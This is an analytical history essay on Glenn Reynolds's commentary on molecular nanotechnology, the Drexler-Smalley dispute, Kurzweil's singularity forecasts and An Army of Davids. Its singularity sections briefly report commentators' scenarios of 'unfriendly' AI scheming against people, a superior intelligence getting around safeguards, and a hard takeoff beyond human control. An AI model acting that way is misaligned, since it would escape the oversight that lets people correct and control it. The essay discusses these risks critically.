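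Cost is very unlikely to have been the main objection, since five million dollars was only about 0.14 percent of what the Act authorized. The industry was more likely worried about its reputation. A background paper for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing had described both Joy's essay and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about murderous swarms of self-copying robots. A company that sold coatings or laboratory instruments had little to gain from an official study of such machines, and it might lose customers who came to associate its products with them.

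Mark Modzelewski, who headed the Alliance, was less candid than Tinker. He told a reporter that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He also mocked bloggers for their "elaborate fantasy" that a cabal had removed the research from the bill. The New Atlantis observed that his own colleague had already described the approach to McCain's staff. Tinker's version is more believable, since it fits the newsletter and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

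### Reynolds against Modzelewski

Reynolds thought the Alliance's caution was bad public relations. In a column from about December 2003, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Reynolds: Nanotech business community shortsighted*, he wrote that nanotechnology was starting to look ordinary and that this might cut short serious discussion of its implications. He believed businesses hoped it would. He added that genetically modified foods had also reached the market without much discussion, and it had not gone well for their makers.

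He developed the argument in "A Tale of Two Nanotechs" on 28 January 2004. Scientists and visionaries, he wrote, wanted advanced research to move quickly and a broad public debate before the technology arrived. Business people found such talk too "spooky" and feared that it would keep products off the market. Reynolds granted that people used to stain-resistant trousers and early medical devices might react more calmly to talk of gray goo, and that it made sense to build the Wright brothers' airplane before worrying about intercontinental missiles. But he was skeptical of the business view, because attempts to close down debate had not worked well for other technologies. DuCharme liked the column but thought the division too simple, since some scientists, including Smalley, sided with business.

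In another column from early 2004, "The Nano-Ostrich Approach Doesn't Work", Reynolds warned that the industry might be caught between the visionaries and environmentalists. Modzelewski replied in e-mails, calling Reynolds's writings "nutty diatribes" and saying he pitied the Tennessee taxpayers who paid the professor's salary. He also wrote that the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials were a serious matter, that the industry was dealing with them through research, discussion and task forces, and that Drexler's ideas had nothing to do with those effects. He did not think the industry was caught between two sides, because he considered Drexler's supporters too marginal to count as one.

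Modzelewski had been less measured when environmentalists raised the same concerns. In July 2003 Greenpeace published *Future Technologies, Today's Choices*, which Lovy discussed at length on NanoBot. The report warned that some new materials might be a new class of non-biodegradable pollutant, and that scientists had done little research on how nanomaterials affect living things. It also acknowledged possible environmental benefits and called for more analysis. Modzelewski called the report "industrial terrorism" and a way to raise funds, and said campaigners were repeating what had worked against genetically modified foods. Lovy also criticized the report, but he thought Modzelewski's reaction perfectly matched Greenpeace's picture of industry as irresponsible.

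Reynolds and Modzelewski both used genetically modified food as a warning, but Reynolds blamed the industry's silence and Modzelewski blamed the campaigners. The comparison suits Reynolds's argument less well than he supposed, because people fought over modified crops that were already on sale. The nearest equivalents in nanotechnology were sunscreens and coatings, and companies could discuss the safety of those openly without taking any position on assemblers.

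Modzelewski resigned in May 2004. According to The New Atlantis' *Nano News, Robot Nurses, Racing Sperm, etc*, several sources said that his public remarks had irked the companies he represented. Drexler's side had also made cooperation harder. In comments that the Foresight Institute reposted, Lovy passed on a complaint that public attacks by the institute and its allies made business leaders reluctant to invite them to meetings. In June, Drexler and Phoenix published a paper explaining that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming, self-copying machines and that its equipment could be "no more mobile than a desktop printer". This was a useful concession if the industry's main worry was gray goo, but it came six months after the law.

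### The four classes

On 11 December 2003, eight days after Bush signed the Act, the science advisory board of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) heard from a panel on nanotechnology. Treder, in *CRN Makes Presentation to EPA*, gives the date. Phoenix was one of the speakers and Reynolds another. Reynolds divided the field into four classes:

- fake, where "nano" is mainly a marketing term;
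- simple, such as stronger materials and coatings;
- major, meaning advanced devices that fall short of assemblers;
- spooky, or true molecular nanotechnology.

He described the meeting in a TCS column that he later reused in *An Army of Davids*. In the excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *Reynolds on EPA nanotech meeting*, he says he told the board that only the last class raised serious ethical or regulatory issues. He adds that the many recent claims that spooky nanotechnology was impossible seemed to come mostly from fear of ethical or regulatory scrutiny.

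The claim about regulation was already doubtful. On the day of the panel, the EPA closed a call for research proposals on the toxicity of manufactured nanomaterials and their movement through the environment. Its staff wanted to know, among other things, whether such materials could build up in cells. The following March, Vicki Colvin of Rice University told the president's science advisers that there was "no consensus" about the safety of engineered nanomaterials, according to the American Institute of Physics news item *President's S&T Council Briefed on Nanotechnology Issues* (2004).

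Roland Clift of the University of Surrey explained part of the difficulty at a later workshop, recorded in the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Nanotechnology, Biotechnology, and Information Technology* (2005). The properties of particles between 1 and 100 nanometers across depend on their size and surface area rather than on the material's bulk behavior. A substance that is harmless in larger pieces might be harmful at that scale, and standard tests for toxicity, persistence and accumulation in living things might not detect the difference. Clift thought a precautionary approach would suggest a moratorium on certain uses, including fuel additives and groundwater cleanup. He also expected manufacturers to make many nanoparticles at the point of use, which would make a ban on production irrelevant.

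The National Academies' *Implications of Nanotechnology for Environmental Health Research* (2005) identified metal oxides, which belong to Reynolds's "simple" class and are used in sunscreens, cosmetics and scratch-resistant coatings, as the largest group of nanomaterials then on the market. It also listed them among the materials that might need regulation. The evidence showed how little was known about the risks and did not prove harm, so a defender of Reynolds could say that ordinary chemical regulation would be enough. But participants in the 2005 workshop concluded that the usual methods of assessing toxicity and risk needed modification. Modzelewski, though rude, had a better sense than Reynolds of where the immediate regulatory problem lay.

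Reynolds's claims about motives were better supported, at least for the Alliance. Smalley, the most prominent scientist to call assemblers impossible, also believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. But he had chemical objections too, and a bad motive would not make them wrong.

### Drexler and Smalley

On 1 December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between Drexler and Smalley, introduced by Baum (2003), under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article, he had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them.

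Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbors, so nothing has to hold each atom separately. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley tried to turn the comparison with enzymes into a dilemma. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water. It could not produce silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

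Drexler chose the second option. His factories would contain no enzymes, and conveyors and positioning devices, rather than a liquid, would bring molecules together. The machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were supposed to meet. Nearby groups of atoms could do the work of solvents and catalysts. If a reaction gave the wrong product, a designer would change the conditions or make something else.

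Smalley, unpersuaded, wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. Controlling them would take something very like an enzyme. He expected the list of reactions that mechanical positioning could reliably produce to be "a very, very short list". He closed by accusing Drexler of having scared children.

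Smalley overstated his case about water, since chemists had known from the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. This offers a way out of the dilemma he posed, but it doesn't provide the tools Drexler needed. Drexler relied on calculations and computer models, and no one had built the machinery. At root, they disagreed about how many useful reactions positioning alone can control, which only experiments could settle. Two days before Bush signed the law, Drexler twice asked for an independent scientific review. Congress had removed such a review from the bill.

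Other scientists were less certain than either man. *TNT Weekly* reported, in a passage that the Foresight Institute quoted, that few of the scientists it had contacted dismissed molecular manufacturing outright, though many were skeptical and most knew the subject only superficially. "Impossible" was therefore too strong, but Reynolds was wrong to treat the objection as mostly a matter of public relations.

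### The 2006 study and the field since then

The National Research Council published the study in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*, its review of the federal program. As Reynolds had hoped, the committee interpreted its assignment broadly and also examined Drexler's proposals. It found that self-assembly could make simple materials and devices but was unlikely to produce complex objects in large quantities, because the chance of an error rises with the number of parts. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a product with a million parts has no faults about 37 percent of the time, and one with a billion parts almost never does. A builder of complex products would need a way to correct or tolerate faults, and Drexler had included redundancy in his designs for this purpose.

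The committee accepted that theorists could calculate how molecular manufacturing systems might perform, but concluded that no one could yet reliably predict their speed, error rates or the range of reactions they could carry out. It favored funding experiments that could be tied to the theory. The committee did not confirm Smalley's claim that such systems were impossible, nor did it give Drexler the timetable and research agenda his supporters had wanted.

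Researchers have since become much better at placing atoms. *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (Nature, 2025), from Silicon Quantum Computing in Sydney, describes a small quantum processor built around clusters of phosphorus atoms. To make such a device, researchers use the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to remove hydrogen from chosen spots on a silicon surface. Phosphorus from a gas attaches to the bare spots, and the researchers then grow more silicon over the top. The method is extremely precise, but it is more like stenciling than like using an assembler, because the tip clears the sites and does not carry building blocks to them. It also works with only a few materials.

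Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) called the remaining obstacles to nanotechnology solvable and suggested that some of the solutions might be found in the human body. By the end of 2025, no one had yet publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or a factory of the kind Drexler described to Smalley.

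## The singularity and An Army of Davids

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, published in the fall of 2005, forecast that advances in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology would transform human life within a few decades. Reynolds interviewed Kurzweil for Instapundit in September and reviewed the book in a national newspaper on 1 October. The following March, Reynolds published his own book, *An Army of Davids*, with one chapter on nanotechnology and another on the singularity.

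### The review of Kurzweil

A mailing-list copy of The Wall Street Journal's *Here It Comes* (2005) has no byline, but Zenpundit's blog post *A Point of Singularity* quotes the same passages and names Reynolds as the reviewer.

Reynolds wrote that people expect the future to bring steadily more of the same, but that most technological progress is exponential. The difference is small at first and then becomes enormous. Suppose a computer's capacity doubles from one unit to two in two years. Someone who expects it to keep gaining one unit every two years will predict eleven units after twenty years. If capacity keeps doubling, it will reach 1,024 units.

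On this basis Reynolds called Kurzweil's case "closely argued" and reported his forecast that the singularity was three or four decades away. He wrote that Kurzweil expected, by then or soon after, 300-year lifespans, a head-sized computer more powerful than all living human brains combined, and assemblers that could make almost anything.

The economist John Quiggin was more doubtful. In *Singularity draft review*, a post signed John Q (2005), he accepted that computer chips were improving exponentially but saw little sign of such progress elsewhere. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and he thought nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. Even for chips, the industry's plans covered only about another hundredfold increase in computing power.

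Quiggin thought that whether faster chips would speed up everything else depended on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more on computing, and it takes up a growing share of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less, and its contribution to growth fades. He thought purchases had so far risen slightly more than enough to offset falling prices. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he thought very fast growth was plausible enough to plan for. Reynolds took for granted the claim most in need of evidence, that the exponential pattern held for most technology.

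Reynolds was also too quick to treat the dispute about nanotechnology as settled. He called Kurzweil's replies to Smalley "a pleasure to read" but thought Kurzweil was fighting a battle "already won", because skeptics now worried that advanced technologies would work too well. At most this shows that the public argument had changed, not that anyone had answered Smalley's chemical objections. Quiggin, writing the same week, saw "a lot of hype but little real progress".

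### Dangers and slow government

In the review, Reynolds also called the book partly a cautionary tale and passed on Kurzweil's warnings about genetically enhanced pathogens, military nanobots and "unfriendly" artificial intelligences that scheme against people. He found these scenarios more credible because Kurzweil was enthusiastic about technology.

Kurzweil's remedies were close to those Reynolds had recommended since 2000. Kurzweil also rejected relinquishment and wanted precautions like the Asilomar rules, along with more work on antiviral drugs, rapid vaccines, defensive nanotechnology and AI designed to remain friendly. Reynolds was persuaded but doubted that anyone would act in time.

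Reynolds thought government's slowness was often good. In the 1980s he had attended a House subcommittee hearing on whether the United States should build its own version of Minitel, the French state-funded text network. The internet made Minitel obsolete before Congress could pay for a copy. But officials also adapted slowly to new diseases such as avian flu, and he asked what would happen when the danger grew exponentially.

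Reynolds answered in part that private companies might do better, as they had against computer viruses, and that rapid vaccine production could earn billions. Vaccines are a favorable example for his argument because customers pay for their own protection. A safeguard that keeps one company's AI from harming strangers mostly benefits people who are not its customers, so the company has less reason to pay for it. Reynolds seems to have shared some of this doubt, since he ended by wishing that more people would follow Kurzweil's advice before the singularity arrived.

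Reynolds gave Kurzweil too much credit on AI, however. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, pointed out that Kurzweil described detailed disaster scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but, in the same section, none for AI. Kurzweil expected AI to share human values because people would merge with it. He also conceded that no purely technical strategy would work against a hostile AI, since a greater intelligence would find a way around a lesser one's measures. Reynolds's review omits this concession, which undermines the hope that better technology will always supply the defense. Hibbard proposed designing machines that would not want to get around the safeguards, and regulating AI as strictly as other dangerous technologies.

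Hibbard also noted that on 17 October, about two weeks after Reynolds's review, Kurzweil and Bill Joy argued in the New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Reynolds had praised Kurzweil for rejecting relinquishment, yet Kurzweil thought some knowledge too dangerous to share. Opposing publication was still much less than giving up research, because the scientists had already done the work.

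### The interview and the software problem

In the Instapundit interview, Kurzweil explained how machines would become intelligent. He and Reynolds already knew each other. Foresight Institute's *Reynolds interviews Kurzweil* identifies Kurzweil as one of the institute's advisors, a connection the text of the newspaper review does not mention.

Kurzweil said that most informed observers now accepted his forecasts for hardware. By 2030, he expected, a thousand dollars would buy about a thousand times the computing power of a human brain. The remaining controversy was about software, since a fast computer does not know how to think. His answer was to copy the brain's methods:

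1. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year, and new tools could already show individual connections between neurons firing.
2. Researchers had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half the brain's neurons.
3. By the mid-2020s they would have effective models of the whole brain.
4. Engineers would use what they had learned to build machines that matched people at tasks such as recognizing patterns, and that could also share knowledge at electronic speed.

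The economist Arnold Kling, who had objected to Kurzweil's forecasts, quoted this passage on Econlib in 2005 and said that it answered his objections "generically". One of Kling's readers was less satisfied and pointed out that scientists did not understand how several important classes of drugs worked, let alone the conscious mind.

The reader had a point. Kurzweil mentioned an IBM project to simulate about 10,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, or 8.6 million times as many. A simulation that doubled in size every year would reach that number in about 23 years, around 2028, which is not far from Kurzweil's date. But simulating every neuron would not necessarily show how the brain reasons, just as a complete wiring diagram of a computer does not explain the program it is running. Kurzweil's third step therefore depends on progress in understanding, for which he offered no comparable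 growth curve.

Kurzweil's forecast ended with the feedback loop that Good and Vinge had described, which would speed up until people without enhancements could no longer follow. In the part of the interview that the blog Isegoria excerpted, he called this point the singularity and described what led up to it as "an intimate merger" between people and their technology.

### Vinge's version and Reynolds's

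Vinge was much less sure that people would share in the machines' progress. He had written in 1993 that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's "tool". In September 2005, the month of the Kurzweil interview, he gave a talk that distinguished a "soft takeoff", in which machine intelligence grows gradually, from a sudden "hard takeoff". His outline for the talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), lists several ways a hard takeoff might begin, including an innocent experiment and the "chaotic climax of a military arms race".

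Vinge was more hopeful about a soft takeoff. He thought there were very good arguments that banning research was futile, but he also thought amplifying human intelligence might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway point. This might not slow the transition, but it could leave time for thought and some control. Vinge saw the merger of people and machines as something to try for, while Kurzweil tended to treat it as the expected outcome.

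Reynolds was closer to Kurzweil, though he called himself "a big fan" of Vinge. In his announcement of an April 2006 podcast interview with Vinge, preserved in P2P Foundation's *Vernor Vinge on the P2P-Based Singularity*, he highlighted the idea that the singularity might come from ordinary people linked by powerful computers rather than from superhuman AI. This was one of the routes Vinge had proposed in 1993, and the one that best suited Reynolds, who had just published a book about the power of ordinary people. He added that Vinge's new novel, *Rainbows End*, was set in "pretty much an Army of Davids kind of world". The podcast also covered the prospect of human extinction, so Reynolds did not hide the darker possibilities, but they had little influence on what he expected.

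Reynolds and Vinge also defined the singularity differently. In his review, Reynolds described it as the time when technology has changed society so much that present-day predictions will probably be badly wrong. He left out superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered essential. Under Reynolds's definition, cheap assemblers and long lives could amount to a singularity on their own.

### How the columns became chapters

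Why Homeschool's *Book review* (2007) called *An Army of Davids* "a repacking of his columns". This is largely accurate for the nanotechnology chapter, "Empowering the Really Little Guys".

One source was the TCS column about the Environmental Protection Agency meeting. Game the World's *Testify, Professor!*, an engineer's post of 23 December 2003, called the column new, which dates it to within about two weeks of the meeting. The post quotes a passage where Reynolds says people underestimate high-strength materials. He wrote that materials science isn't sexy the way robots are, but that making aircraft or cars ten or fifty times lighter or stronger would have enormous consequences. The passage appears unchanged in the book.

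The book also repeats, nearly word for word, his statement that only "spooky" nanotechnology raised serious ethical or regulatory issues, but the next sentence is different. In the column, as the Foresight Institute excerpted it, Reynolds said he would not "waste too many pixels" on his own views and linked to a draft of his law article.

He made a smaller change to his complaint about the nanotechnology industry. According to the Foresight Institute, he warned in the column that serious discussion might end as nanotechnology "looks more quotidian". In the book he changed this phrase to "becomes commonplace", which is plainer English for a general readership.

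These are copyedits. Reynolds left his claim about regulation as it was, although the evidence against it had grown since 2003.

Other parts of the book have similar origins. A TCS column called "Horizontal Knowledge", mentioned in Seth's Blog's *Horizontal Knowledge* (2005), was about information that spreads among loosely connected people instead of coming down from experts, and the book has a section on the same idea. Walker (2003), in *Che's Lounge*, praised an article in which Reynolds and Sean Kirby described a "comfy-chair revolution" of wireless networks and informal meeting places. Reynolds later used the phrase as a chapter title.

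### Nanotechnology as individual power

In *An Army of Davids*, Reynolds argues that technology is returning to individuals the power that industry had concentrated in large organizations. Big plants could once undersell small workshops, but cheap computers later let one person publish to the world or record an album at home, and Reynolds had done both. He thought nanotechnology would do the same for physical goods. In passages quoted by the Foresight Institute, he called it potentially "the ultimate empowerer of ordinary people" and expected a change as large as the Industrial Revolution "but in a different direction".

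The economics follow from the assembler Reynolds had described in the Kurzweil review, which works from "sunlight and dirt". If energy and raw materials cost almost nothing and the machine can copy itself, competition will push the price of an ordinary object toward the cost of its design. Someone with an assembler and free designs could make a car or a medical scanner without a factory or a high income.

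Some things would stay expensive. An assembler cannot make more land in the center of a city or more hours in a day, so tenants would still pay rent, and anyone who wanted a human teacher or nurse would still pay for that person's time. As goods became cheaper, people would probably spend more of their income on what remained scarce. Landowners and companies that held the rights to popular designs could gain a great deal, so near-free goods would make people richer but not necessarily equal.

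Reynolds did not expect governments to disappear. In a description of the book reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Army of Davids*, he wrote that people who use the internet are still subject to coercion in the real world. He gave the end of Napster, the music-sharing service, as evidence that "these constraints do work". This is sensible, but it is somewhat at odds with his argument that a ban on nanotechnology would fail. He could reply that Napster was a company with a known address, unlike a hidden laboratory. Even so, the example suggests that governments could keep assemblers away from most ordinary people, the book's subject.

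Reynolds remained enthusiastic after the book appeared. In a column for The Examiner, he chose nanotechnology as one of four technologies that deserved speeding up. According to the Foresight Institute's *"Faster please" on nanotechnology*, he acknowledged that it was still mainly a source of strong materials, sensors and filters, and said the real payoff would come with molecular manufacturing.

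### The singularity chapter

The book's last full chapter is about the singularity. Challies' *Book Review* quotes its definition, "the point at which technological change has become so great" that people struggle to predict what comes next. Like the newspaper review, it does not mention superhuman intelligence.

Reynolds focused on individuals. He wrote that they would soon have powers once thought to belong only to "nation-states, superheroes or gods". His examples included regrown limbs, great strength, x-ray vision and underwater breathing. He compared such enhancements to pacemakers and steroid treatments, which people accept without feeling less human. He also expected people to get used to rapid change, much as drivers get used to scenery passing at speed.

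The pacemaker comparison is a good reply to someone who finds any alteration of the body repugnant, but it is less useful against Vinge. He feared a world in which something cleverer than people made the important decisions, and a person with a pacemaker is still in charge. The comparison with driving also conflicts with the chapter's own definition of the singularity. If life after the singularity is unpredictable, nobody can know that people will get used to it easily.

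The chapter also assumes that new powers will spread widely. Hibbard, by contrast, expected unregulated AI to widen the gap between winners and losers, because rich and powerful people would get the enhancements first. He thought differences in intelligence between people could eventually exceed those between today's humans and their pets. Recording equipment and blogging software did become cheap enough for almost everyone, which supports Reynolds. But a person with far greater intelligence might be able to keep others from getting it, whereas a better studio doesn't give a musician that power.

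### Reception

Newspaper reviews were mostly favorable. The Week's *An Army of Davids* quotes John Podhoretz of the New York Post, who called the book "infectiously optimistic", and Frank Wilson of the Philadelphia Inquirer, who considered it a must-read but warned that Reynolds might lose some readers when he discusses aging and space colonies. Kurzweil endorsed the book. Spinuzzi (2006), in *Reading :: An Army of Davids*, recommended it above other popular books on networked technology, but noted that it simplified a good deal and left out the criticisms found in scholarly work.

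Several readers had trouble with the second half. Challies liked the material on blogging and horizontal knowledge but thought the book then strayed from its subject. He objected that a 4,000-ton Chinese spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions is hardly a David, and complained that Reynolds called people "Luddites" without taking their concerns seriously. In *Review of An Army of Davids by Glenn Reynolds*, Heleen (2006) found the book hard to read because it lacked structure, a common fault in books made from columns. But the nanotechnology chapter does fit the thesis, since a machine that could make almost anything would greatly empower individuals.

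Andrew Keen, a critic of internet culture, wrote the harshest review, *Army of One*, in the Washington Examiner. He noted Reynolds's admission that a reader's view of these changes depends on whether people are more often good than bad, and complained that Reynolds never examined the question seriously. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2006) sided with Reynolds, arguing that good people greatly outnumber bad ones and could act like an immune system for society. Neither review addressed Joy's worry that a single attacker might do enough damage to make the good majority irrelevant.

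Fourmilab's reviewer expected intelligent, motivated people to prosper outside large companies, but worried instead about people of average or below-average ability, for whom technology had already eliminated whole categories of jobs. The reviewer suspected that a law professor, surrounded by able and ambitious students, might easily overlook this.

### The 2005 forecasts in 2026

By late 2026 the expectations about AI that Reynolds passed on had held up better than those about nanotechnology. AI systems could do much of the work of skilled programmers and had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so Kurzweil's date of about 2030 for human-level machines no longer looked eccentric. Kurzweil was wrong about the method, because engineers built these systems by training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without a working model of the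 whole brain. Meanwhile nobody had built a general-purpose assembler or come close to living for 300 years. Reynolds's worry about slow government had become more pressing, and "unfriendly" AI, one item on his list in 2005, had become a subject for legislatures and heads of government. The outcome for the Davids was mixed, because hundreds of millions of ordinary people could use powerful AI, but the companies that built the strongest systems were among the largest in the world.
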